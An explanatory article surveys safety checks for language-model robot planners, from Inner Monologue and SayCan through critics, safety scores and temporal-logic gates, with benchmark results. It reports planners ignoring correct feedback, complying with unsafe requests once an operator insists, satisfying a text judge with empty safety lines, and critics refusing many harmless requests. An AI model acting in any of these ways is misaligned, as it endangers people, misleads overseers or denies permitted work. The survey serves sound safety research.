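# Safety and ethics feedback modules for language-model robot planners

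## How a language-model robot planner uses feedback

A robot that takes instructions in everyday language has to turn a request such as "bring me a drink" into movements. Since 2022, many research systems have used a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, as the planner. The planner turns the instruction into a sequence of skills, which are short actions the robot can already perform, such as driving to a table or picking up a cup. While the robot works, other programs, called feedback modules, report to the planner what the camera shows and whether the last skill worked. A checking module is a feedback module that judges whether a plan or an action is safe or ethically acceptable.

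*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which a Google robotics team first released in July 2022, proposes giving a robot planner safety and ethics modules. The proposal takes up half a sentence in a paragraph on future work. The rest of the paper covers simpler kinds of feedback, but the way they work shows why a checking module looked easy to add and where it could fail.

### One pass through the planning loop

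In one of the team's example runs, a person in an office kitchen asked the robot to bring a drink from the table. The planner first chose the skill "go to the table", and the robot drove there. The planner then received a scene description, a line of text that lists the objects in view: a coke and a lime soda. It produced a question about which kind of drink the person wanted, and the person answered that they wanted something with caffeine. The planner chose "pick up coke", but the grasp failed. A success detector, a program that estimates from camera images whether a skill has worked, reported the failure, and the planner chose "pick up coke" again. This time the robot picked up the can, brought it over and put it down, and the planner ended the run.

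This cycle of choosing a skill, carrying it out, receiving feedback and choosing again is the planning loop. The loop uses a single text, which opens with a few worked examples and then the person's instruction. Each skill and report then goes at the end. The language model reads the whole text and continues it with the next skill. A failed grasp appears as a short tag in brackets, "success: no". The team did not have to retrain the language model to react to the tag, because the worked examples include several failed pick-ups followed by a second try.

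A new module can join the feedback loop if its output can be put into words. Huang and colleagues used success reports, lists of objects, running accounts of which sub-goals the robot had reached, and a person's free-form answers to the planner's questions. An objection to a dangerous plan is also text, so it seems that it could be added in the same way.

### How SayCan chooses a skill

The kitchen robot took its method of choosing skills from an earlier system, SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built to deal with a basic weakness of language models as planners. A model that has only read text has no information about the room. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner when there is none in the building. SayCan therefore restricts the planner to a fixed list of skills and gives each one a score:

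score of a skill = P(the skill is the right next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill succeeds, given the current scene)

The robot performs the skill with the highest score, which is the product of two factors. The first comes from the language model, which assigns a probability to the text label of every skill on a list, given the instruction and the steps so far. The second comes from a value function, a separate network trained by trial and error with a reward of 1 for a completed skill and 0 otherwise, so the reward it predicts is also an estimate of the chance of success. Multiplying the two assumes that a failed skill makes no progress on the instruction and that a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model gave it.

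Suppose that after a spill, the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The robot is still across the kitchen, so its chance of success might be 0.1 for picking up a sponge and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

Ahn and colleagues tried the system on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged the plan correct for 84% of them and the robot's performance successful for 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the team removed the second factor and relied on the language model's probabilities alone, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%.

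SayCan has little ability to recover when a skill fails partway through a task. After the robot tries a skill, the algorithm adds the skill's name to the text whether or not it worked. If the robot fails to pick up a can, the text still implies that it is holding the can, so the language model is unlikely to give "pick up the can" a high probability again, even though the value functions take account of the current scene. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the planner may lack the feedback it needs when a skill fails or the surroundings change. SayCan's scoring rule also has no term for harm. A skill scores well if it fits the instruction and the robot can do it, and a dangerous skill scores lower only if the language model happens to give it a low probability.

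### What feedback added

*Inner Monologue* added the missing reports to the planner's prompt. The kitchen experiment compared plain SayCan with two versions of the new system across 120 evaluations. One version received success reports, and the other received both success and object reports. In some runs, people disturbed the robot to make a skill fail.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
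|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, undisturbed | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Manipulation and driving, undisturbed | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Manipulation, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Manipulation and driving, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the disturbed runs, where SayCan could not detect that it needed to try again. Because the 120 evaluations are spread over this many cells, each percentage is based on few attempts, and the totals are more reliable.

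The last column needs a larger qualification, because in the kitchen a person looked at what the robot's camera saw and typed in the object reports. The team did this to find out how much a planner gains from object reports that are as accurate as possible. The success detector ran automatically, so the rise from 30.8% to 48.7% came from automatic feedback, but the further rise to 60.4% relied on a person's reports.

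Automatic object recognition still fell well short at the time. The preprint *Inner Monologue* (2022) compares two off-the-shelf object detectors on ten kitchen episodes in its appendix. ViLD missed 28% of the objects, though 85.7% of those it reported were really there. MDETR missed only 12.5%, but fewer than 40% of its reports were right. The team thought this performance reasonable for models with no training on that kitchen, and it may be for fetching snacks. Missed objects are a bigger problem for a checking module that works from the detector's list, because it cannot flag a hazard that the list leaves out.

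A second experiment used no human reports. A robot arm at a table had to finish a stack of three blocks, or sort toy fruit and bottles onto separate plates, while the team added random errors to its movements. With one list of objects at the start and no later feedback, the arm succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after every step raised this to 45%, success reports alone to 40%, and both together to 90%. The two kinds of report helped with different failures. One of the three blocks was hidden at first, so it was missing from the opening list and a planner without updates could not plan for it. A planner without success reports moved on after a failed grasp. The percentages are rough because they are averages over ten runs, but the gap between 20% and 90% is unlikely to be due to chance.

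The object list and the success report both came from MDETR, so they were not fully independent. The success detector took the centre of the box that MDETR drew around an object and checked whether it was within 3 centimetres of the intended position for stacking, or 10 centimetres for sorting. According to the appendix, the boxes were sometimes too large, too small or well off-centre, and they were less accurate in cluttered scenes. A bad box could therefore make both reports wrong at once, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that either was correct.

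More feedback did not help on every task. In a simulated version of the table, where a script read perfectly accurate reports from the simulator, success reports raised the success rate for putting blocks into bowls of matching colour from 56% to 70%, but the rate for putting all the blocks into one bowl fell from 52% to 46%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the drop may well be noise.

### Where the feedback went wrong

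Huang and colleagues reported three kinds of error. A false negative, where the detector reports failure although the skill worked, makes the robot repeat a finished step. A false positive, where the detector reports success although the skill failed, does more damage because the planner chooses every later step as if, for example, a can were in the gripper. Third, the planner sometimes proposed skills with objects that were not in the scene, even though the reports it received showed that they were absent.

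The kitchen's success detector produced more information than the planner received. A network took the images from before and after the skill, along with the skill's name, and returned a probability that the skill had worked. If the probability fell below a threshold, a failure tag went into the text. To reduce false positives, the team added a second network that picked, from all the listed skills, the one that best explained the change between the two images. The detector counted a skill as successful only if the first network's probability was high enough and the second network picked that same skill. The planner received none of these numbers. In the kitchen's worked examples, a success leaves no tag, so the text is the same whether a skill barely passed, passed with near certainty, or failed undetected.

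In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect performance. Their simulated robot used a success detector to decide when to return control to the planner, and they falsified the detector's answers at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, performance rose slightly. At the higher rates, false positives reduced performance sharply, probably because the planner moved on to a new command too early, while false negatives reduced it only moderately. Hu and colleagues note that the experiment may understate the harm from real detectors' false negatives. They falsified each answer independently, so a wrong "no" was usually followed by a correct "yes" moments later. A real detector that misjudges a scene will tend to keep misjudging it while the scene looks the same.

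Neither paper has a remedy for a planner that disregards correct reports, which may be the most awkward of the three errors for safety. Feedback in this design is text that makes some continuations more likely, and this is often enough. After receiving a message that a block was too heavy to lift, the planner proposed finding a lighter one. When a person said "please stop", it ended the task, although none of its worked examples had shown this. Huang and colleagues add that such behaviour was inconsistent. An ethical objection delivered as text would likewise influence the planner without guaranteeing that it complied. Designs that followed the suggestion handle this differently, with some returning a comment or a score to the planner and others stopping the action outright.

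### Two suggestions for future work

The paper proposes two directions for future work. The first is to replace the human who supplies information, which the team writes could be possible as programs that caption images and answer questions about them improve. The second is to find better ways to combine sources that may be inaccurate, such as using text to describe how uncertain a feedback module is, or adding modules for the "safety and ethics" of proposed plans. The paper builds neither of these examples, includes no experiment on dangerous instructions, and does not describe what an ethics module would take in or return.

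The first example addresses a defect that the experiments exposed. "Probably picked up the can, 60% sure" gives a planner more information than a missing tag does, and the planner might then have the robot look again before driving off. Hu and colleagues' detector goes a small step in this direction, since it can output "uncertain" as well as "yes" or "no".

The second example, a safety or ethics module, fits its heading less well. Such a module is another source that may be wrong, so adding it gives the planner more to combine but no better way to combine it. It also differs from the modules the team had tested. A success detector runs after an action, when a mistake usually means another attempt at the grasp. A module that judges proposed plans has to run before the robot moves, and the 2022 planning loop had no step for this. It is also less clear what would make the module's answer correct,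 because a second look can settle whether the can is in the gripper but not whether the robot should bring a third beer to someone who has asked for it.

The two proposals are also in tension. In the kitchen, a person typed in the object lists and answered the planner's questions, and could have settled doubtful cases. The first proposal removes that person, so no one would be there to decide when the second proposal's modules give uncertain or conflicting results.

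### How planners work in 2026

The separation between a planner and the programs that move the robot has lasted. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes as a family of three models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") is the planner. It takes in the instruction and the camera's view, works out the steps, follows the robot's progress and corrects course when a step fails. A separate action model, which shares the name Gemini Robotics 2 with the family, turns each step into motor commands for a humanoid or a two-armed robot. The third is a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself. Google is not alone in this. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026)

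A November overview of the field lists more than a dozen other planner models and describes Google's ER line as having grown from a reasoning model into an orchestrator of action models.

*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model's information sheet, confirms that the planner still produces only text. It moves the robot by calling tools. The planner writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back as text. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can declare an action model or a navigation program as such a tool, and can also stream live video to the planner.

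Google's developer guide *Task orchestration* includes a short program that shows the feedback loop in its simplest form. The planner receives one picture of a blue block and an orange bowl and can call two functions, one that moves the arm and one that opens or closes the gripper. The program runs each call, sends back a result and repeats until the planner makes no more calls or reaches a limit of 15 rounds. Because the robot is a mock-up, every result is "success" and the planner receives no new picture. If a developer connected a real arm and changed nothing else, the planner would report the task as finished even if the gripper had closed without picking anything up.

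Two changes since 2022 matter when adding a checking module. First, planners no longer choose from a fixed list of skills. The action model in the previous generation, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) documents, already accepted open-ended language instructions, so there is no finite list to vet in advance or for SayCan's rule to score item by item. Second, the planner now produces much of the feedback itself. It interprets the images and detects success, whereas *Inner Monologue* used separate modules for both. This saves much engineering work, but a planner that misreads the scene may now misjudge the result for the same reason.

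These planners are much better than those of 2022, but they still make every kind of mistake that Huang and colleagues listed. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a total failure rate of 22% on long tasks, made up of 9% for wrong plans, 4% for ending a step too early or too late, and 9% for failures of the action model. With a general-purpose model as planner, the total was 44.5%, more than half of it from wrong plans. For the 2026 planner, Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy at finding when a key event happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Sorting frames into five bands of progress towards a finished task is harder, and the planner's accuracy there is 57.4%.

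Written reports can help even a planner that has camera images, if they add information the planner did not get from the images. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, a planner with camera images alone completed 38.8% of long tasks. Adding a plain description of the scene did not improve on that (35.7%), but adding a description that included which objects were touching, taken from the simulator, raised the rate to 52.4%. Giving the planner a longer record of its earlier steps in the same run made almost no difference, which is a reason to doubt that an objection raised several steps earlier will still affect the plan.

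Unlike the 2022 loop, a tool call presents the next action as text before the robot carries it out, so software can inspect the request first. Google DeepMind has begun to test whether the planner itself can do this inspection, using ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that covers the refusal of unsafe calls. For now, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transportation.

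## Checks that comment on or score a plan

A critic is a checking module that gives the planner feedback but cannot stop it. The feedback can be a written objection that the planner uses to revise the plan, or a score that makes a dangerous plan less likely to be chosen.

A critic is a second program to run and maintain, so there has to be a reason not to leave safety to the planner. The argument for a separate critic has three premises:

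1. Planners produce dangerous plans, and better planning ability does not cure this.
2. A second examiner notices dangers that the planner missed.
3. The planner acts on the objection.

A critic is useful only if the planner produces dangerous plans without it, the critic detects the danger, and the planner changes its plans in response.

### Whether better planners make safer plans

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks built to test whether better planners are also safer. In the paper's main example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer keeps it from the child.

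The team wrote every task in a formal planning language that lists the objects, the available actions, the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. Some actions have a hidden effect. For example, placing a knife on the table adds to a danger counter if a child is near the table. The description given to the planner includes the child's position but leaves out the counter and the rule behind it. A conventional program then steps through the plan and records whether it reached the goal and whether the counter increased. No language model judges the result, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

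Zhang and colleagues ran 23 language models on 1,044 of the tasks, which they had chosen because a panel of seven models found them hard. They accessed the commercial models in November 2025, five months before the study appeared. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. The five strongest planners differed widely in how safely they planned:

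| Model | Tasks with a working plan | Share of working plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (with reasoning) | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

The safety of weak planners is harder to assess because their plans may fail before reaching a dangerous step. The team therefore also ran every plan in a lenient mode that supplied whatever each action needed, so that even a broken plan would show whether it led to danger. The 18 open models ranged in size from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 0.4% to 99.3% of plans worked, while 38% to 57% avoided danger in the lenient mode. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in working plans but only 4.5 points in plans that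 avoided danger.

The share of plans that both worked and were safe was close to the success rate multiplied by the safety rate. For DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, the product was 56.5% (0.993 × 0.569) and the measured share was 56.3%. Larger open models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

This supports the premise as far as planning ability goes, but training might still make a planner safer. Three of the commercial models avoided danger on 71% to 81% of the tasks, well above every open model, but their developers publish too little about training to show why. If developers can train planners to avoid danger, a critic will have fewer dangerous plans to catch.

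The rates also come from deliberately hard tasks, so they do not estimate how often a household robot would do harm. The dangers vary in seriousness too. A language model drafted the tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those they reviewed, but the set still includes salting a dish without first checking how salty it is, which counts as a failure just as the knife example does.

One smaller experiment supports splitting planning and safety checking between two programs. When Zhang and colleagues added up to 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini still nearly always produced working plans, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points. A planner with a lot of other text to process may overlook dangers it would otherwise avoid, and a separate critic can work from a shorter text.

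Results for newer models are more divided. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six of them harmless instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. One instruction was to put whatever needs cooling in the fridge, but the fridge was for reagents and one of the items was a Salmonella culture. Alt presented each task in six ways, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Two GPT models acted unsafely in at most 10% of runs in every presentation, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 11% to 31%. Three models with downloadable weights acted unsafely in 80% to 90% of runs on the simulated arm, though one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave unsafe answers only 2% of the time in chat.

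### What a second examiner notices

DeepSeek's result suggests that a model can recognise a danger when asked about it and still cause it when it has a task to finish. If so, even a second copy of the planner could be a useful critic. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested judging and planning separately in the same nine models. In the judging test, models read a description of a household scene and one action, such as wiping a stove burner, and classified the action as safe or unsafe. Half of the 1,000 cases were unsafe, for instance because the burner was still hot. In the planning test, the models wrote whole plans, averaging more than 20 steps, for scenes with about 12 potential hazards each. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but completed only 78.2% of the planning tasks safely, and every other model completed fewer than 65% of them safely.

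Part of this gap arises because risk accumulates over the steps of a plan. A planner that avoided danger with 99% reliability at each step would complete 20 steps safely only 82% of the time. This is also a reason to add a critic, which can examine one step at a time. A danger then gets through only if the planner proposes it and the critic misses it, although two similar models may well miss the same dangers. The test also overstates the critic's ability, because Farag and colleagues supplied a complete and accurate description of every scene.

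In Alt's experiment, a language-model classifier found that the planner had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of all unsafe runs. In some of these, the planner first declined, then complied when a scripted operator insisted. When the planner was controlling the robot step by step, it flagged the hazard in 55% of the unsafe runs and did not mention it in 32%. An objection from a check would therefore have added new information in about a third of these failures, and in most of the others it would have repeated a warning the planner had already written.

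A critic can add more when it uses information that the planner lacks. In *RoboCritics* (2026), GPT-4o writes a program for a robot, and five conventional functions examine the path the robot takes when the program runs. One function computes the volume that the robot's links sweep through. It returns a warning if that volume exceeds half of the permitted workspace, and an error if the robot leaves the workspace. Another looks for pinch points, where two links come close enough together to trap something. GPT-4o uses these reports to revise its program. A second language model that read only the program would have to estimate these results. However, functions that measure distances and volumes cannot recognise that a beaker holds bleach.

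### Whether the planner acts on the objection

The clearest example of a critic that works through written comments is SAFER, which Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, built for teams of different robots. They split the work between two language models because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Over a long task, safety rules compete for that space with the record of earlier steps. A run goes as follows:

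1. The planner receives the goal, the robots' positions and abilities, and their observations, and writes a plan.
2. A second language model, the auditor, receives the goal, the plan and a list of safety rules. It looks for faults such as two robots using the same space, or a step that depends on something that has not happened yet, and writes its objections.
3. The planner receives its own plan together with the objections, and an instruction to revise the plan so that it takes them into account.
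4. The robots carry out the revised plan, while another module reports failures and successes to the planner.
5. To measure the result, a third language model acts as judge. It compares the final plan with 15 risk criteria and counts the violations.

Khan and colleagues want the auditor to catch faulty plans, such as one that lands a drone on a checkout counter while a robot arm is still working there, or one in which an arm grabs an object and never puts it down.

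They tested SAFER on 40 tasks in five scenes. With GPT-4o, the auditor cut violations by 47%. With DeepSeek-R1, they report a cut of 77.5%, but they measured it against GPT-4o without an auditor, so the figure also includes the effect of changing the model. Averaging over the scenes, and working back from the percentages to the run without an auditor, gives:

| Configuration | Violations per task | Steps per task |
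|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without auditor | about 35 | |
| GPT-4o with auditor | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with auditor | 7.8 | 19.3 |

The 47% figure is the fair comparison. It is good evidence that a planner changes its plan in response to another model's criticism, but weaker evidence that the plans became safe. GPT-4o's plans still had more than one violation per step after the audit, so either they remained poor or the judge counts violations very liberally. The judge also evaluates the text of the plan and checks for much the same faults as the auditor. A planner can satisfy both by adding a line such as "check that the area is clear", which doesn't make anyone safer unless the robot can perform the check.

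*SafeMind* (2025) reports a similar gain from three modules that check the instruction, the plan and the individual actions. The first two draw on a library of written warnings, such as not to put electronic devices near water. With GPT-4o as the planner, 71.9% of cases were free of violations, compared with 47.4% for the best of five designs without these modules. A language model did the scoring here too. The researchers derived the library from 300 tasks in the same benchmark. They left those tasks out of the test, but the warnings probably still suited the remaining tasks better than they would suit tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen.

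A planner can ignore any critic, as the planner in *Inner Monologue* sometimes ignored correct reports. SAFER reduces this risk by making the revision a separate request, so that the objection is not one line among many. *TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024) retrieves up to five relevant safety regulations for each action that the planner proposes. A GPT-4 inspector first decides whether a regulation applies and then whether the action breaks it. If it does, the inspector names the regulation, explains the violation and discusses a revision with the planner. The planner sometimes repeats the same mistake after this exchange. The system then halts the process, which makes the inspector a gate, a checking module that can stop an action.

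Hua and colleagues tested TrustAgent on 70 cases from housekeeping, finance, medicine, food and chemistry. GPT-4 simulated the tools and also scored the results from 0 (a severe risk is likely) to 3 (certainly no risk). For the medical cases, they compared the inspector with the simpler measure of putting the relevant regulations in the planner's prompt:

| Planner | Neither measure | Regulations in the prompt | Inspector |
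|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.65 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Claude 2 | 1.33 | 2.56 | 2.43 |
| Claude Instant | 1.73 | 2.46 | 2.60 |
| Mixtral | 0.85 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 2.04 |

The inspector helped the four weaker planners a great deal. GPT-4 did slightly worse with it, which may be noise in so few cases, but there is no sign that GPT-4 gained from having a second copy of itself review its plans. For GPT-4 and Claude 2, adding the regulations to the prompt worked better than the inspector. This weakens the case for a separate critic, because part of what a critic contributes may simply be the rules, which a developer can give to the planner directly.

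### Scores in place of comments

A planner cannot ignore a critic whose verdict enters the choice as a number. SayCan already multiplied a language model's probability by the chance that the skill would succeed. Some of the *Inner Monologue* team extended this to safety. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, multiplied the language model's probability by scores from any number of other models or rules:

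combined score = language score × feasibility score × safety score × preference score

Suppose only the language and safety scores count, and there are two candidate plans. The language model gives plan A a score of 0.6 and plan B 0.3. The safety model gives A 0.2 and B 0.9. The combined scores are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B, so B ranks higher even though the language model scored A twice as high.

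The result depends on the safety model's exact numbers. If it had scored plan A above 0.45, the robot would have chosen A. Multiplying the scores also sets no minimum for safety. If the only alternative to A had a language score of 0.1 and a safety score of 0.95, its product would be 0.095, and the robot would carry out A despite A's poor safety score.

Grounded Decoding scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the language model writes the plan, rather than scoring whole plans. It multiplies the model's score for each possible token by other scores, such as one for safety. After "pick up the", the language model may favour "knife", but a safety score near zero leads the system to choose another word. The planner therefore no longer needs SayCan's fixed list of skills. When compared directly, SayCan succeeded 64% of the time and the simplest version of Grounded Decoding 50%, but SayCan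 processed over 100 times as many tokens.

The experiments used a simple keyword rule for the safety score. In a simulated box-packing task, knives and red boxes stood for hazards, and any command containing "red" or "knife" received a safety score close to zero. Using the feasibility, safety and preference scores together raised success from 11% with the language model alone to 79%, but this result does not show how much the safety score contributed. The keyword rule would also penalize a command to move a knife out of a child's reach.

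Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planner*, replaced the hand-written rule with a network trained on simulated runs to predict how many collisions each skill would cause with each object. They considered the raw numbers hard for the planner to interpret, so their system turns them into sentences that rank the options, starting with the safest. In the most difficult simulated scene, with at least five objects on and around a chair, the module reduced the average number of collisions from 10.6 to 6.2 and hardly changed the success rate (82%, against 83% without it). On a real arm, with ten runs at each level of clutter, the planner with the module succeeded in 70% of runs on the most crowded table. Without it, the planner reached straight for the target and failed every time.

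Scores also do not give a reason, so the planner does not learn what to change. *Safe Planner* partly answers this objection, because a planner that also has camera images can often find the reason itself. In one task, the robot had to fetch a strawberry box from under a can of tomatoes, and with the ranking, the planner moved the can first. But a ranking also leaves out how large the risks are, so the planner sees one option ranked safest even when all of them are dangerous.

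Written objections give a reason, but the reason may be wrong. The small checking model in *EMBGuard* (2026) was right 92.1% of the time when it judged a case safe, but its accuracy at identifying hazards was 23.4%. An objection that names the wrong hazard can lead the planner to revise the wrong step.

### The cost of an overcautious critic

Critics also object to harmless plans. In tests by Farag and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro caught nearly every unsafe action but passed only 77.3% of the safe ones. If it made such errors independently at each step, it would pass a harmless 20-step plan less than 1% of the time. Qwen3-32B caught fewer unsafe actions, 91.8%, but passed 93.4% of the safe ones, and by the same calculation it would pass about a quarter of harmless 20-step plans. Real plans should pass more often, because the researchers made many of the safe cases by changing the hazardous detail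 in a scene, and most steps in a kitchen are easier to judge. In *EMBGuard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 42.8% of the safe cases, compared with 61.5% for the small checking model.

False alarms can make a planner less useful. With all of TrustAgent's safety measures on, GPT-4's safety score in housekeeping rose from 1.80 to 2.57 out of 3, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.90 to 1.24, also out of 3. Housekeeping was the worst case of the five fields for GPT-4. Averaged over all five, its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.51 to 1.59, and Hua and colleagues argue that safety and helpfulness support each other.

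A critic's false alarm leads only to another round of revision if the planner can recognise that the objection is groundless and keep its plan. Some results support this. The design in *SafeMind* completed 93.8% of tasks, about as many as the best design without safety modules. But a planner that is free to reject objections can also reject a sound one. Grading objections by severity helps a little. With *RoboCritics*, a planner can weigh a warning against the task and treat an error as a fault that it has to fix.

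## Checks that can block a plan

A gate, unlike a critic, can stop an action before the robot carries it out. It sits between the planner and the robot's controls, so the action stays blocked whatever the planner writes next.

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compared safety rules written only in a language model's prompt with rules enforced by ordinary software, using a simulator in which the model sent commands to several robots. The rate of false dispatches (commands that should not have gone to a robot) was 23% with the rules in the prompt, the same as when the prompt held only a list of skills, and 0% with enforcement. The researchers also introduced eight faults. Without enforcement, the planner sent all eight forbidden steps, and six of them moved a robot. With enforcement, the software blocked all eight and stopped nothing harmless, although eight cases are too few for a precise estimate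 of its reliability.

A gate removes bad steps but does not supply better ones. The gate in *SAGE* (2026) checks whether an action is possible, and it blocked 206 actions by four planner models on 38 tasks. A typical example is picking up an object the robot has not yet located. In a second test, on 305 tasks, the gate made plans more valid but no more likely to reach the right goal.

False alarms are also more disruptive than they are with a critic, because when a check blocks a harmless action, the planner has to find another way or give up the task.

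### Rules in temporal logic

Many gates use rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The basic units are propositions, which are either true or false at each step, such as "the robot holds a knife". Besides the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", the language has four operators for time:

- G p: p is true at every step from now on ("always").
- F p: p is true at some step, now or later ("eventually").
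- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true.

The rule "always, if the robot holds a knife, it is not near a person" becomes:

G(holds_knife → ¬near_person)

The arrow means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not". The part in brackets is false only when the robot holds a knife and is near a person, so the gate blocks any action that would lead to this. The robot can still approach people after putting the knife down, but it can never hand anyone a knife, even a cook who has asked for one.

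A program can check this rule from the current state alone, but other rules require it to remember earlier steps. "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" becomes ¬grabbed(pie) U in(fish, fridge), and the program must track whether the robot has put the fish in the fridge yet. Standard software does this by converting the formula into an automaton, a set of numbered states connected by arrows. Each action moves the automaton along an arrow, and some states mean that the robot has permanently broken the rule.

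A rule can also require a later action, such as closing the fridge after opening it. No single action breaks such a rule, so the gate can intervene only when the planner tries to end the task with the fridge still open.

### The safety chip

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built an early gate of this kind for language-model planners. Despite its name, the safety chip is software. It works as follows:

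1. A person states a rule in everyday language.
2. GPT-4 translates the rule into temporal logic. It picks out the objects and places in the sentence, matches them to a fixed vocabulary of propositions such as agent_at(bathroom), and writes the formula.
3. An expert checks that the formula matches what the person meant, which is easier than writing it from scratch.
4. Software joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, which serves as the monitor.
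5. Before each action, the monitor works out which propositions the action would change and advances the automaton. If the rules could no longer be satisfied after that, the chip removes the action.
6. GPT-4 receives the rules, the forbidden action and the changes it would have caused, and writes an explanation. The planner receives this as an error message and chooses again.

In one example, the planner had to reach the toilet under two rules that required entering the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. It first proposed walking to the bathroom. After an explanation of why that broke a rule, it proposed the living room instead, and after a second explanation it planned the correct route, starting with the bedroom. The automaton determined whether each step broke a rule, and GPT-4 only put the reason into words.

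Yang and colleagues tested the chip on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects. A run counted as safe if the robot broke no rule.

| Version | Rooms: success | Rooms: safe | Objects: success | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
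| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% in the last row is nearly true by definition, because the experiment judged safety by the same automaton that did the blocking, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The row above it is more informative. Without the expert, some translations were wrong, and the wrong rules let violations through and also stopped the planner from finishing tasks it could otherwise do. With correct rules, blocking barely reduced the number of tasks the planner finished, though the tasks were made easier by a prompt that included a worked solution for each one.

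The team also ran two tasks on a real four-legged Spot robot with up to ten rules. With the chip, every run was safe and 98% succeeded. With the rules in the prompt, 34% of runs were safe, and no run was safe with more than five rules. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The chip stopped the robot, while planners without it tried to finish the task and broke the rules. Yang and colleagues published the work in 2024 with the same results.

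### Screening the instruction before planning

The safety chip accepts any instruction and monitors only the actions. If nobody has written a rule about hot water and toddlers, it will let the robot serve hot water to a toddler. *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) added a check on the instruction itself. A language model breaks the request into actions, people, objects and place, then examines it at three levels: law and social norms, the organisation's policies, and harm to the particular person, such as from an allergy. Each level returns "forbidden" or "permissible", and the default is "permissible".

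They tried this on 621 requests, of which 494 were unsafe, and compared it with the same models under an ordinary prompt:

| Model | Unsafe accepted, ordinary prompt | Unsafe accepted, SafePlan | Safe accepted, ordinary prompt | Safe accepted, SafePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.3% | 7.1% | 100% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 6.3% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.8% | 7.7% | 100% | 57.5% |

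SafePlan refused 29% to 43% of the harmless requests, which is a lot for a household robot. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it also accepted 28.9% of the unsafe requests for personal assistance, where people depend on the robot most, compared with 4.7% of those for handling objects.

SafePlan's logic-like rules are part of a prompt, and a language model applies them. A language model also runs the second stage. It writes conditions that the robot's program must meet, checks the program against them up to three times, and blocks it if it fails every time. On 18 simulated tasks that earlier systems had failed, this stage raised the average success rate from 22% to between 84% and 95%. But this rate counts blocking a faulty program as a success, and most of the faults were ordinary errors, such as using an object that was not in the room.

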